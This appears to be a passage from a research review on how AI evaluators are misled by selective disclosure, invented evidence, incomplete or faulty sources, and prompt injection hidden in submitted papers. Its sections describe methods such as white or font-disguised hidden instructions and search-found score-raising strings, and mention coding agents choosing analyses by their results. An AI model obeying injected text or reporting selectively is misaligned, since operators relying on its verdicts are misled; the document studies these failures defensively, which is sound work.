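In an intermediate case, the outcomes form five groups of four, and outcomes within a group always agree. The best result is then the best of five, so the probability that the supplement works, given only that result, is 1/(1 + 0.226), or about 82%. If the full table shows one significant group and four non-significant ones, the probability is 0.0064/(0.0064 + 0.2036), or about 3%. Correlation therefore makes selective reporting less misleading but also makes the full table less decisive.

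### Why withholding can backfire

An evaluator that knows evidence exists can count its absence against the supplier. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this with boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and may label it vaguely or not at all, but can't lie. A buyer who reads "at least six apples" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a box with no label is empty.

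Once sellers expect buyers to reason this way, any seller with at least one apple does best to reveal the true number. The sellers with the fullest boxes label them to stand out from the average. This lowers the average among the unlabelled boxes, which gives the sellers with the next-fullest boxes a reason to label theirs. Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman concludes that even a monopolist who will never see the customer again can't mislead a buyer who reasons this way.

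Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who holds N pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything missing is as unfavourable as it could be, so the salesman discloses everything. Milgrom points out that the buyer in this model can in effect verify the claim "I have reported everything I know". In the sleep trial, the evaluator would need the total number of outcomes, 20, before it could count the 19 missing ones against the supplier.

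Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only *k* of the N pieces. The salesman then reports the *k* best, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst one reported. The 61% figure comes from this case, with one outcome reported out of 20. A strict word limit can put an evaluator in the same position, because even honest suppliers then have to leave things out.

### When suppliers can safely stay silent

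Unravelling fails if a supplier might have nothing to report. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose quality tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, so the buyer can't tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. Suppose half of all products are good and 40% of tests are inconclusive. Out of 100 sellers, all 50 with bad products and 20 of the 50 with good products stay silent, so a silent seller's product has a 29% chance of being good. If every test gave a clear result, that chance would be zero.

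Disclosure may also cost something, such as an audit fee or the loss of a trade secret. If a label costs as much as 10 apples, and every number of apples is equally likely, sellers with fewer than about 20 apples leave their boxes unlabelled. Buyers then value an unlabelled box at about 10 apples, which is also what a seller with 20 would have left after paying for the label.

However, *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that full disclosure can still occur with moderate costs when very bad outcomes are common enough, because buyers then think so poorly of silent sellers that paying to disclose is worthwhile. The model also covers sellers who may have nothing to report, by treating them as facing an infinite disclosure cost. The paper's data on company earnings forecasts include many voluntary announcements of bad news, which standard models with a known, fixed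 cost would rule out. If buyers don't know a seller's costs, they can't tell whether silence reflects bad news or expensive disclosure.

The receiver also has to be sceptical enough. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this in a laboratory game. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more for higher guesses, and receivers earned more for accurate ones. In theory, every sender with a 2 or above should reveal it, and receivers should guess 1 when they see nothing.

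In the main sessions, with 324 participants, about 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 revealed the number, but most of those with a 2 did not. Hiding a 2 was the most profitable choice, because receivers guessed too high when the sender stayed silent. Receivers understood that senders hid 1s but underestimated how often they revealed 2s and 3s. Over 45 rounds, play reached the theoretical prediction only when participants learned the true number after every round and sometimes played the other role. Telling participants late in the session what the overall disclosure rates were was not enough.

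An evaluator that reads each submission in a fresh context gets no such feedback unless its training or its operator provides it. Even a perfectly sceptical evaluator will not make suppliers disclose more unless they expect silence to hurt them.

### Persuasion with nothing withheld

A supplier can mislead an evaluator even when it must report everything it finds, because it may still choose what to look for. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. By law, the prosecutor must report the full result of an investigation, but he decides which forensic tests to order and whom to question.

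Out of 100 defendants, 30 of whom are guilty, the prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the judge sees this result, the probability of guilt is 30/60, just enough to convict. The other 40 are certainly innocent, and she acquits them. She convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty. She makes no mistake in her reasoning and knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

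An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to 30 convictions, and one that revealed nothing would lead to none. With the prosecutor's design, the judge reaches the right verdict for 70 of 100 defendants, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation, so only the prosecutor benefits.

When the prior probability of guilt is below the judge's threshold for conviction, the prosecutor can achieve a conviction rate of at most the prior divided by the threshold. Here that is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If the judge required 90% certainty, it would be 33%. A higher threshold limits what the prosecutor can gain, but treating silence as bad news doesn't help the judge because the prosecutor has withheld nothing. A company can use the same strategy by testing its product against a weak competitor and publishing every result.

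The judge has to know how often the investigation wrongly points to guilt. If she thought it did so for only 5% of innocent defendants, she would put the probability of guilt at 90% when it was really 50%. The prosecutor also needs to know the prior probability of guilt. Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, studies a version in which an experienced judge knows it but an inexperienced prosecutor doesn't. If only 25% of defendants were guilty, the investigation designed for a prior of 30% would raise the probability of guilt to just 44%, and the judge would acquit everyone.

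Language models only partly resemble the perfect reasoners in these theoretical models. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had language models judge historical criminal trials from London's Old Bailey as the evidence came in. The larger models' estimates of guilt correlated moderately with those given by Bayes' rule, and the smaller models' estimates correlated less.

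In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025), stronger models were better at moving a small Llama model towards a chosen opinion, and training by trial and error considerably improved a weak persuader. The persuaders wrote free-form arguments, so some of their success may have come from rhetoric rather than from choosing which facts to reveal.

### Invented evidence

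All these models assume that suppliers can't lie. A supplier who fabricates data adds false evidence instead of withholding true evidence, and an evaluator can catch this only if the false data conflicts with something it can see or already knows. For example, if 20 people each give a whole-number rating, their average can't be 3.27, because the ratings would have to add up to 65.4. But a supplier who invents 20 individual ratings and calculates the average from them will pass this check. If a real trial could have produced the same numbers, the evaluator can't tell from the submission whether they were fabricated.

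Knowing how suppliers select evidence doesn't protect an evaluator from invented evidence, and neither does receiving a complete table. Suppose 10% of suppliers would submit an invented table showing strong effects whether or not their product works, while the rest submit honest tables that show conclusively whether it does. With even prior odds, a convincing table raises the probability that the product works to 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91%. A more impressive table can't raise it further if fabricators can invent that one just as easily.

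*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI reviewers accept invented research. GPT-5 wrote papers on AI topics without running any experiments, making up the results and figures. It used five strategies, separately and together: claiming extraordinary improvements, choosing flattering comparisons, adding elaborate statistics, polishing the presentation, and hiding a flaw in a proof. Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed the papers from the text alone and could not run code to check the results.

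The acceptance rate depended on the strategy and the pass mark. One pass mark was meant to match the 31.7% acceptance rate of ICLR 2025, a major AI conference. At that mark, the acceptance rate ranged from 32% for invented papers with flattering comparisons to 67% for those claiming extraordinary improvements. Invented papers were thus accepted at least about as often as real submissions, and sometimes about twice as often. The often-quoted figure of 82% is for the most successful strategy at a slightly lower pass mark. The study did not compare the invented papers with honest papers written by GPT-5, so some of their success may come from GPT-5's writing rather than the manipulation.

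Depending on the strategy, at least one of the three reviewers raised an integrity concern for 31% to 52% of the papers. The reviewer that raised the most concerns, o3, still gave passing scores to between 26% and 52% of the papers it had flagged, so an operator who reads only the score would miss those warnings. When Jiang and colleagues added an explicit check for fabrication to the review instructions, the share of papers with a concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%.

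In a separate test with 50 real and 50 invented papers, o3 classified 67% correctly when it also wrote a review and 57% when it only looked for fabrication. The other two models scored between 45% and 56%, which is close to guessing. A better reader could still have found signs of invention, since some papers contained a deliberate flaw in a proof and o3's 67% suggests there were other clues. These models date from early 2025 and current ones may well catch more, but no reviewer limited to the text can catch an invention that is consistent with everything it knows.

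Even o3's better result would be hard to use. It flagged 82% of the invented papers but also 45% of the real ones. If 2% of a conference's submissions were invented, only about 3.6% of the papers o3 flagged would be invented, and the organisers would have to investigate nearly half of all submissions to find them.

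## What evaluators do with missing, incomplete and conflicting evidence

An evaluator can't recover evidence it wasn't given, but it could say that something is missing or decline to judge. Three experiments from 2026 tested what evaluators do when they lack the source behind a text, rely on an incomplete record, or receive conflicting evidence.

### Judging without the source

In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, the assistant's reply about the cost of a second floor misled the evaluator because it looked like good behaviour. The reply was fluent, and the assistant declined to guess when the information seemed insufficient.

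One study used seven public datasets and varied only what the evaluators saw. Measured by balanced accuracy across three evaluators, a stronger evaluator did not make up for a missing source. In another test, the same three had to quote the words that were wrong. Their scores, from 0 to 1, combined the share of errors they found with the share of their reported errors that were real. Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable of the three, scored 0.217 without the source, while a mid-tier model scored 0.336 with it.

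Evaluators were often too suspicious when they had no source to check against. When Gemini 2.5 Flash checked sentences from news summaries without seeing the articles, it flagged 93% of the faulty sentences but also 80% of the correct ones, so a flag was weak evidence of an error. With the articles, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences, but it also caught slightly fewer of the faulty ones.

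An evaluator may also rely on its own beliefs. Gemini flagged 20% of correct answers to factual questions when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question. Kumar and colleagues suggest that seeing the question led the evaluator to guess the answer and mark down anything that differed from its guess. The wording of the two prompts also differed, so this explanation is uncertain.

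### Substitute documents and partial sources

A plausible but wrong document can do more harm than no document. Gemini raised 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer with no source, 7.5 with the right source, and 20.9 with the source for a different item of the same kind and length. The wrong source also increased the share of real errors Gemini found from 61% to 76%, probably because it flagged more text and some of the extra flags landed on errors by chance.

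Many operators have a human-written reference answer they could show the evaluator, but even a correct one can mislead it. On news summaries, Gemini's balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 with the article alone to 0.618 with the article and a correct reference summary. Any summary leaves things out, and the evaluator apparently treated accurate sentences as unsupported when the reference did not mention them. On questions with a single right answer, however, balanced accuracy was higher with the reference answer (0.919) than with the background text (0.852).

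Which part of the source is missing matters more than how much. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the evaluator found nearly as many errors as with the full source, but it raised 3.73 false alarms per error-free answer instead of 3.36, so the result missed the target Kumar and colleagues had set in advance. When they removed those relevant sentences and kept everything else, false alarms nearly tripled. Mixing the full source with up to ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors found by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

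### Acting on an uninformed verdict

Many systems send an evaluator's complaints back to the model that wrote the text and ask it to revise. Kumar and colleagues tested whether this helps when the evaluator lacks the relevant material. The evaluator did not see the instructions for instruction following or the problem for arithmetic. For question answering, it saw the question but not the background text. The revising model still had its original task. The table shows the percentage of instructions met or answers correct after one round of revision, measured by an automatic check rather than another evaluator.

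| | Instruction following | Question answering | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84 | 77 | 88 |
| Feedback from an evaluator without the material | 70 | 73 | 85 |
| Feedback from an evaluator with the material | 88 | 78 | 86 |
| Told only to revise | 87 | 74 | 69 |

On instruction following, uninformed feedback was clearly worse than none. It led the model to break 331 requirements it had already met and to fix only 90 it had missed. On question answering, uninformed feedback had about the same result as a bare instruction to revise, so the missing material may not explain the loss. On arithmetic, the bare instruction did the most damage, perhaps because it made the model doubt correct solutions without giving it anything new to check.

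Hiding an entire task from an evaluator is unrealistic, so the researchers also tested an evaluator that saw the user's request but not the requirements on format, length and keywords. This resembles the common setup where an operator puts such rules in separate instructions. Revising based on the evaluator's feedback lowered the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points, while asking for a revision without feedback raised it by about 6.

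The benefit of informed feedback depended on the evaluator. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini and could see the material, its feedback improved results on all three tasks, by 6 to 16 points. Feedback it gave without seeing the material still made results worse on all three.

### How far to trust these measurements

Kumar and colleagues, who work at the company Hosho, recorded their predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet confirm when the predictions were made. They tested 81 predictions, and the results met the numerical threshold for 32 and went in the predicted direction for 50. They report the failures openly, but several findings, including the one about 11% of the source, come from one run on one dataset with one evaluator.

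The basic benefit of seeing the source is better established, since it appeared in all eleven parts of a collection of human-labelled claims. It was small for dialogue and for summaries of long documents. But for translations from English into two other languages, showing the English original reduced the share of errors the evaluator found by 7 to 11 percentage points.

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* appears to support the same conclusion on a much larger scale. In the study, 15 models predicted the ratings that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had given to more than 6,000 political claims. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives each of the six possible ratings equal weight, the best setup scored 0.90 with curated evidence and 0.27 without it. Extra reasoning added only 0.06 on average. But the curated evidence consisted of summaries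 of PolitiFact's own articles, so the models were often reading the reasons for the rating they had to predict. The study therefore shows that models can use a good source when they have one, but not that they could reach the same verdicts from raw evidence.

### A register with gaps

Evaluators can also do worse with a reference record than without one. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this with internet standards known as RFCs, whose publisher keeps an index of which newer document replaced which older one. The evaluators checked answers to questions of the form "As of this date, which document specifies this topic?" For each of 48 replacements, the researchers wrote one wrong answer and three correct ones:

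- a wrong answer, citing the old document after its replacement had appeared;
- a correct answer, citing the new document;
- a correct answer, citing the old document on a date before its replacement existed;
- a correct answer, citing an old document from another pair, which a newer one had updated but not replaced.

The last two guard against shortcuts, because an evaluator that objects to every old document would catch all the wrong answers without checking anything. In a pilot, the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 wrong answers but also objected to 43 of the 48 answers that cited an old document before it was replaced. The four evaluators in the main experiment almost never made that mistake. A catch also counted only if the evaluator gave the right reason, so calling an outdated citation a "content error" did not count.

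Each evaluator saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. The researchers had deleted any sentence from the abstracts that announced the replacement, so the evaluator had to infer it. Most versions of the test also included the register's line about the cited document. When the register was correct, every evaluator caught 47 or 48 of the 48 wrong answers, but a simple lookup would have done the same without a language model.

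Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the register, so it wrongly listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". The table shows how many of these errors each evaluator caught when the researchers presented the same incomplete register in different ways.

| Evaluator | No register | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Labelled an unverified note | "In force", with a warning about gaps |
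|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Gemini passed 23 of the 24 wrong answers without comment, although it had caught nearly all of them when it had no register. One of the newer documents was titled "Reclassification of RFC 1142 to Historic", and Gemini still accepted an answer that cited RFC 1142. False information can't fully explain the drop, because Gemini also caught fewer wrong answers when the register contained only the true statement that no replacement was recorded.

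The drop also occurred when the researchers deleted a different random half. Gemini's catches fell from 22 to 4, GPT-5.5's from 24 to 10 and Claude's from 19 to 12. The two halves shared 12 replacements, so the evidence covers 36 distinct cases, which is enough to establish the drop but not to rank the evaluators.

### Warnings, and when trusting the register makes sense

When told that the register was incomplete, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude recovered most of the catches they had lost, although Claude's recovery was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Warnings had mixed results when evaluators saw an irrelevant earlier score. The warning about the register described a specific fault, which the evaluators could check against the texts they had.

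The warning also brought back false alarms. Without a register, Gemini wrongly objected to 6 of the 48 documents that a newer document had updated but not replaced, and GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8. With the register, which correctly listed all 48 as in force, neither evaluator made this error. After the warning, they again wrongly objected to 6 and 8. It seems that they went back to relying on the texts rather than weighing them against the register case by case.

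The value of the warning depends on how many replacements the register omits. With it, Gemini caught 21 more of the 24 affected errors (87.5%) but raised 6 more false alarms on the 48 updated documents (12.5%). If missing an error is as bad as raising a false alarm, the warning helps when gaps affect more than one citation for every seven correct citations of updated documents.

Relying on the register would have been sensible for Gemini if the register had been nearly complete. With only the texts, Gemini missed 5 of the 48 wrong answers, or about 10%. With the incomplete register, it missed almost every replacement that the register omitted and none of the others. At those rates, relying on the register produces fewer misses as long as the register omits less than about 11% of replacements. This one omitted 50%, and without the warning, the evaluators had no information about how complete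 it was. But they had both documents, so a careful evaluator could at least have mentioned the discrepancy.

Shah and colleagues checked whether the evaluators had not reported conflicts between the register and the texts because the reply form had no place for them. In an extra run, they added an option to report such a conflict. Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 affected errors, so it could often detect the conflict. GPT-5.5 used it twice, Gemma three times and Claude never, although the number of errors Claude caught in the ordinary way rose from 9 to 13.

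Other collections may be harder for evaluators. A replacement RFC often repeats the title and much of the abstract of the document it replaces, and the evaluators seem to have used this resemblance as a clue. Without a register, Claude caught only 7 of the 15 replacements whose titles differed from those of the documents they replaced. A contract amendment may look nothing like the contract it changes, so an evaluator might miss it even without a faulty register.

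### Choosing a side when the evidence conflicts

An evaluator given all the evidence may still report only one side of it. In *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026), evaluators judged real-world claims using evidence collected by human annotators. The evaluators could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted, or was not enough to decide. On 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, four recent models answered that the evidence supported or refuted the claim 21.3% to 48.0% of the time.

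One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older models answered that the evidence refuted the claim, with an average stated confidence of 0.96. Under the dataset's label, this is an error. But many careful readers would also reject the claim, because it is about masks in general and the exception concerns a small group. The error is therefore less clear-cut than the high confidence makes it seem.

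The instructions strongly favoured the "conflicting" label. They described four situations that called for it, gave three examples that used it, and told evaluators not to reduce a mixed case to "refuted". Xu also tried neutral instructions that only named and briefly explained the four labels. In a third version, the evaluator listed the evidence on each side before receiving the strong instructions. The table shows the percentage of conflicting claims on which each model chose a side.

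| Evaluator | Neutral instructions | Strong instructions | Strong instructions, after listing the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 63.3 | 29.3 | 18.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64.4 | 30.0 | 22.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.1 | 48.0 | 38.9 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.3 | 21.3 | 25.0 |

An operator who only offers a "conflicting" label should therefore expect evaluators to overlook it more often than in the headline figures. The strong instructions helped on conflicting claims and did less harm on one-sided ones. Depending on the model, they prevented 23 to 57 one-sided verdicts on the conflicting claims, while wrong uses of the "conflicting" label rose by 2 to 15 per 100 one-sided claims. (One passage of the paper calls this second change a decrease, but the detailed results point to an increase.) Listing the evidence first was less clearly an improvement. It removed 17 of GPT-5.6 Terra's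 one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims but made the model wrongly call 11 more one-sided claims conflicting. For gpt-oss-120b, it removed 14 one-sided verdicts and added no such errors.

Voting hid some of the disagreement. The older panel chose a side on 27 claims with conflicting evidence, but in 13 of those cases one of its three models had declined to choose and was outvoted. If a single "conflicting" vote could block a one-sided verdict, the panel would have chosen a side on 10% of the claims with conflicting evidence instead of 18.7%, but its accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence would have fallen from 78% to 67%.

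### Seeing the conflict and ruling anyway

Xu also tested whether the evaluators had missed the conflict or had seen it and chosen a side. Each model read the same claim and evidence in a fresh context, with no mention of the earlier verdict. It had to say whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and quote a passage for each.

When asked about conflicting evidence, GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. They rarely reported a conflict in claims where they had correctly chosen a side (7.5% and 11.6%, respectively). The other two models often failed to identify conflicts they had reported earlier, so their answers to this question were not a reliable measure.

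The two models could identify the opposing evidence in about two-thirds of these cases. It is less certain that they noticed it while reaching the verdict, because the second question told them to look for it. A one-sided verdict also isn't necessarily wrong when a model recognises evidence on both sides, since the evidence on one side may be much stronger.

Whether these verdicts were errors depends on whether the dataset's labels are correct. In an attempt to validate the labels, two reviewers independently labelled 20 claims, choosing among five labels, and agreed on only 10. One reviewer identified three claims where the evidence conflicted in a way that a verdict should preserve, and the other identified two, with no overlap. Xu did not complete the main review and presents all the rates as disagreement with the dataset's labels, not as confirmed errors.

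The four models also chose a side between 8.6% and 28.6% of the time on 35 claims that the dataset labels as lacking enough evidence. These rates depend partly on technical details that operators may not control. When a second hosting service ran gpt-oss-120b with the same instructions and no deliberate randomness, 22% of the model's verdicts changed.

### What the three experiments share

In all three experiments, the verdict often looked the same whether or not the evidence justified it. When Gemini passed an answer without comment, a reader could not tell whether it had compared the two standards or copied the register. Nor could a reader tell from a verdict of "refuted" whether all the evidence was against the claim. Giving evaluators a way to report the problem helped only partly. Most rarely reported a conflict with the register, and all sometimes ignored the labels for conflicting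 or insufficient evidence.

The causes differ, however. An evaluator without the source often could not have reached the right verdict, however capable it was. The evaluators that relied on the faulty register usually could have, because most of them caught many of the same errors when they didn't have the register. Retrieving more documents would help an evaluator that lacks the source, but it would not help resolve a conflicting claim when the evaluator already has the evidence on both sides.

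### Accidental gaps and deliberate selection

Nobody in these experiments removed evidence to obtain a particular verdict. Shah and colleagues deleted replacements at random. Kumar and colleagues removed the most relevant parts of the source in one test, but only to measure how much the evaluator depended on them. A supplier who wanted a particular verdict would remove the evidence against it.

An evaluator that copes well with randomly missing evidence may still be easy to mislead with selected evidence. Suppose there are ten equally good studies of a product, three favourable and seven unfavourable, and the evaluator sees only five. If the five are chosen at random, favourable studies are in the majority only about 8% of the time (21 of the 252 possible sets). A supplier who wants a favourable verdict can produce that majority every time by submitting all three favourable studies and two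 of the others.

Few published experiments have tested an evaluator on true evidence chosen by an interested party. The closest is *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which tested systems that search a collection of documents and give the results to a language model to write an answer. For 210 controversial questions, the researchers added factually correct documents that argued for only one side. In one test, the added documents made up an average of 18.9% of the collection on each topic, and the answers of all four models moved towards the favoured side. In tests with four different amounts, adding more documents moved the answers further.

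The documents were true, so checking each statement for accuracy would not have exposed the manipulation. Yang, Dong and colleagues instead sorted the search results by the side they took, gave the model two documents in favour, two against and one neutral, and told it to avoid bias. This reduced the average slant by 0.11 to 0.35 on a scale from −1 (every answer opposes) to +1 (every answer supports). The method works only if the collection still contains documents on both sides. A fixed balance would also mislead on a question with a well-supported answer, because it would give weak evidence as much space as strong evidence.

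These models wrote answers to questions with no agreed answer, so the experiment doesn't measure how often selective evidence makes an evaluator give a wrong verdict. The researchers also only added documents, so the opposing evidence was still available to the search system. A supplier who controls the whole submission can leave that evidence out.

In another experiment, language models supplied the evidence. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 model configurations three favourable and three unfavourable facts about a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. The models wrote either a neutral summary or one on behalf of an institution that wanted, for example, more customers. The institution's goal barely changed which facts they included. The largest shift in favour of the goal, by Llama 3.1 8B, was equivalent to one fact in about every 11 summaries. But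 when writing for the institution, the models more often put favourable facts first and softened unfavourable ones, for instance by describing a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900".

This is weak evidence that models avoid selective reporting in general. There were only six facts of about ten words each, so there was little reason to leave any out of a summary. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked coding agents for a single finding from a large set of possible analyses, the agents did choose one because of its result. *JANUS* also did not test whether the altered summaries changed anyone's verdict.

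A design from research on AI debate could test this more directly. In one setup in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a language model acting as an advocate must argue that a claim is true or that it is false, regardless of the facts. The advocate can draw on a set of sources, while the judge has limited access to evidence and asks follow-up questions. Because the advocate both selects evidence and argues from it, either the selection or the argument could cause a wrong verdict. To isolate the effect of selection, researchers could have the advocate submit passages without argument, and compare the verdicts with those from an equal number of randomly chosen passages and from the full set of sources.

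## How instructions hidden in submitted material change a verdict

A supplier who submits all the evidence in neutral language can still change the verdict by including instructions to the evaluator, such as the line of white text in the sleep trial. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An evaluator that obeys the injected text fails claim 4, which requires it to follow only the operator's instructions.

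### How hidden text reaches the model

A person sees a PDF as a printed page, but many language-model evaluators receive only the text that software extracts from it. Hidden text reaches the evaluator in four steps.

1. The supplier adds text that people won't notice. Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *When Reject Turns into Accept*, used white one-point type in the bottom right corner of the last page.
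2. Software converts the file to text. It keeps the characters but drops their colour and size, so the hidden line now looks like any other sentence.
3. The operator's program joins the converted document to the task instructions in one sequence of tokens.
4. The model computes its answer from the whole sequence, and has to infer which sentences are instructions to follow and which are material to judge.

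The crudest method is to hide the instruction in white text. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) instead used an altered font in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*. A PDF stores each character as a code, and the font determines which shape the page shows for it. With the altered font, a person sees an ordinary copyright notice while the extraction software retrieves an instruction. A search for white text would miss the instruction, but copying the notice into another program would reveal it.

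Whether hidden instructions work depends partly on how the operator handles files. An evaluator that receives only images of the pages gets roughly what a person would see, so the same file could manipulate one system but not another, even if both use the same model.

Databases once had a similar weakness. A visitor could type a database command into a form that asked for a name, and the database would run it. Programmers largely solved this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2025) why this solution doesn't work for language models. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. In the article's example, a recruiter asks a model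 to score a CV that contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate.

### How a model infers who is speaking

Chat systems mark whether text comes from the operator, the user, an outside document or the model's own reasoning, and developers train models to give these sources different authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much the markers affect the model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different markers and trained a simple classifier to recognise the marker from that activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

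They then applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening. In the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, text written in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. The average was 83% with the markers removed and 85% with markers that attributed all the text to the user. Text in the style of a user's message also registered as the user's, even when the markers attributed it to an outside tool. The model seems to identify a speaker mainly by the style of the text.

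The confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak a file, hidden instructions worked 2% of the time when the classifier measured the least confusion and 70% when it measured the most. The experiment tested leaks rather than verdicts, and the correlation doesn't prove that confusion caused them. But it suggests why a sentence in a manuscript can take effect when it sounds like something an operator would write.

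Operators can make the problem worse by putting the document in the user's message. Sahoo and colleagues did this with the papers under review and put the review instructions in the system message, which carries the most authority. Developers train models to do what users ask, so even a model that always knew which message a piece of text came from would have some reason to follow a request inside the paper.

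### Commands, false claims and strings found by search

The simplest hidden text is a direct command to give a high score or ignore the operator's criteria. This contradicts the operator's instructions, so a model that detects the contradiction can disregard the command.

Other hidden text makes false claims about the task or the paper. It might describe the review as a software test in which the scores don't matter, or say that experts have endorsed the paper. These claims are meant to make a high score seem like the right response, so the text doesn't need to oppose the operator's instructions.

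A third approach uses a program to try many strings and keep those that raise the score. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024) showed that adding a five-token phrase to the end of any text could greatly raise the score that models of that time gave it. A person may not recognize such a string as an instruction. Search can also improve an ordinary command, as in *Give a Positive Review Only*, which refines injected text against a simulated reviewer. A supplier can therefore combine the three approaches.

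### Graders at Wharton

In the most carefully controlled experiment on simple commands, *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) from the Wharton School had language models grade 72 student papers and 72 longer professional research papers. The models awarded 0, 1 or 2 points on each of five criteria, for a total out of 10. The grading instructions steered scores towards the middle to leave room for them to rise.

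Each paper appeared in seven versions, one with no injection and six with either a single sentence or a long paragraph injected at the beginning, middle or end. Both texts contained a demand for full marks, and the paragraph also included a claim of authority over all earlier instructions. Every model graded every version ten times, which gave 1,440 grades per model in each condition.

The injections had almost no effect on Claude Opus 4.5. Their effects on GPT-5.2 were also small, with or without a reasoning step. Gemini 3 Pro was less consistent. On the research papers, injections at the beginning or middle raised its scores by more than 10 percentage points, mainly when they were long, while injections at the end had no effect. The average increase across the three models and all conditions was 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a mark out of 10.

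GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, gave scores nearly 20 percentage points higher on average. The long paragraph was up to six times as effective on this model as the single sentence, and was most effective at the end of the paper.

These are average gains, not attack success rates. An average gain of 20 points, or two marks, could mean that every paper gained two marks, or that 40% of papers went from 5 to 10 and the rest didn't change. The difference matters a lot to a supplier who needs a pass mark.

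Models that resisted an injection also rarely mentioned it. The leading models mentioned the injection in only 1.4% of gradings, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.1%. The rate was 4.1% when the injection was in the middle of the paper and 0.1% when it was at the beginning or end. An operator who received a fair grade would therefore usually not learn that the supplier had tried to cheat.

### From reject to accept

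Sahoo and colleagues measured changes in the verdict itself. They had 13 models score papers out of 35, with 21 or more counting as acceptance, and tested 15 hidden texts adapted from known ways of getting around a model's safety training. Eight open-weight models reviewed 200 papers and five commercial ones reviewed 50. For ten of the 13 models, the table shows the largest rise in acceptance rate that any text produced, in percentage points, and how many texts raised the rate by at least 10 points.

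| Reviewer | Largest rise | Texts with a rise of 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 22B | 86 | 10 of 15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 48 | 12 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 47 | 3 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 38 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 |

With 50 papers, two percentage points is one paper, so the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 can't be distinguished from noise. Even the 13 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro seem to be only about six papers. Choosing the best of 15 texts also overstates how well an attacker would do, since an attacker would not normally know in advance which text would work.

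The samples included blank conference templates to test whether a reviewer could be persuaded to accept a submission with no scientific content. These templates made up 30% of the commercial models' sample but 15% of the open-weight models' sample, so the two groups' tests differed slightly. The difference between 0 and 86 points is much too large for this mismatch to explain.

Some of the texts backfired. Claims that a workshop had unanimously praised the paper lowered GPT-5's average score by about one point out of 35 and that of the open-weight model Falcon 3 by about four. For another open-weight model, Tulu 3, scores rose by exactly 35.35 points with 11 of the 15 texts. It had probably started accepting every paper, in which case the content of the hidden text made little difference.

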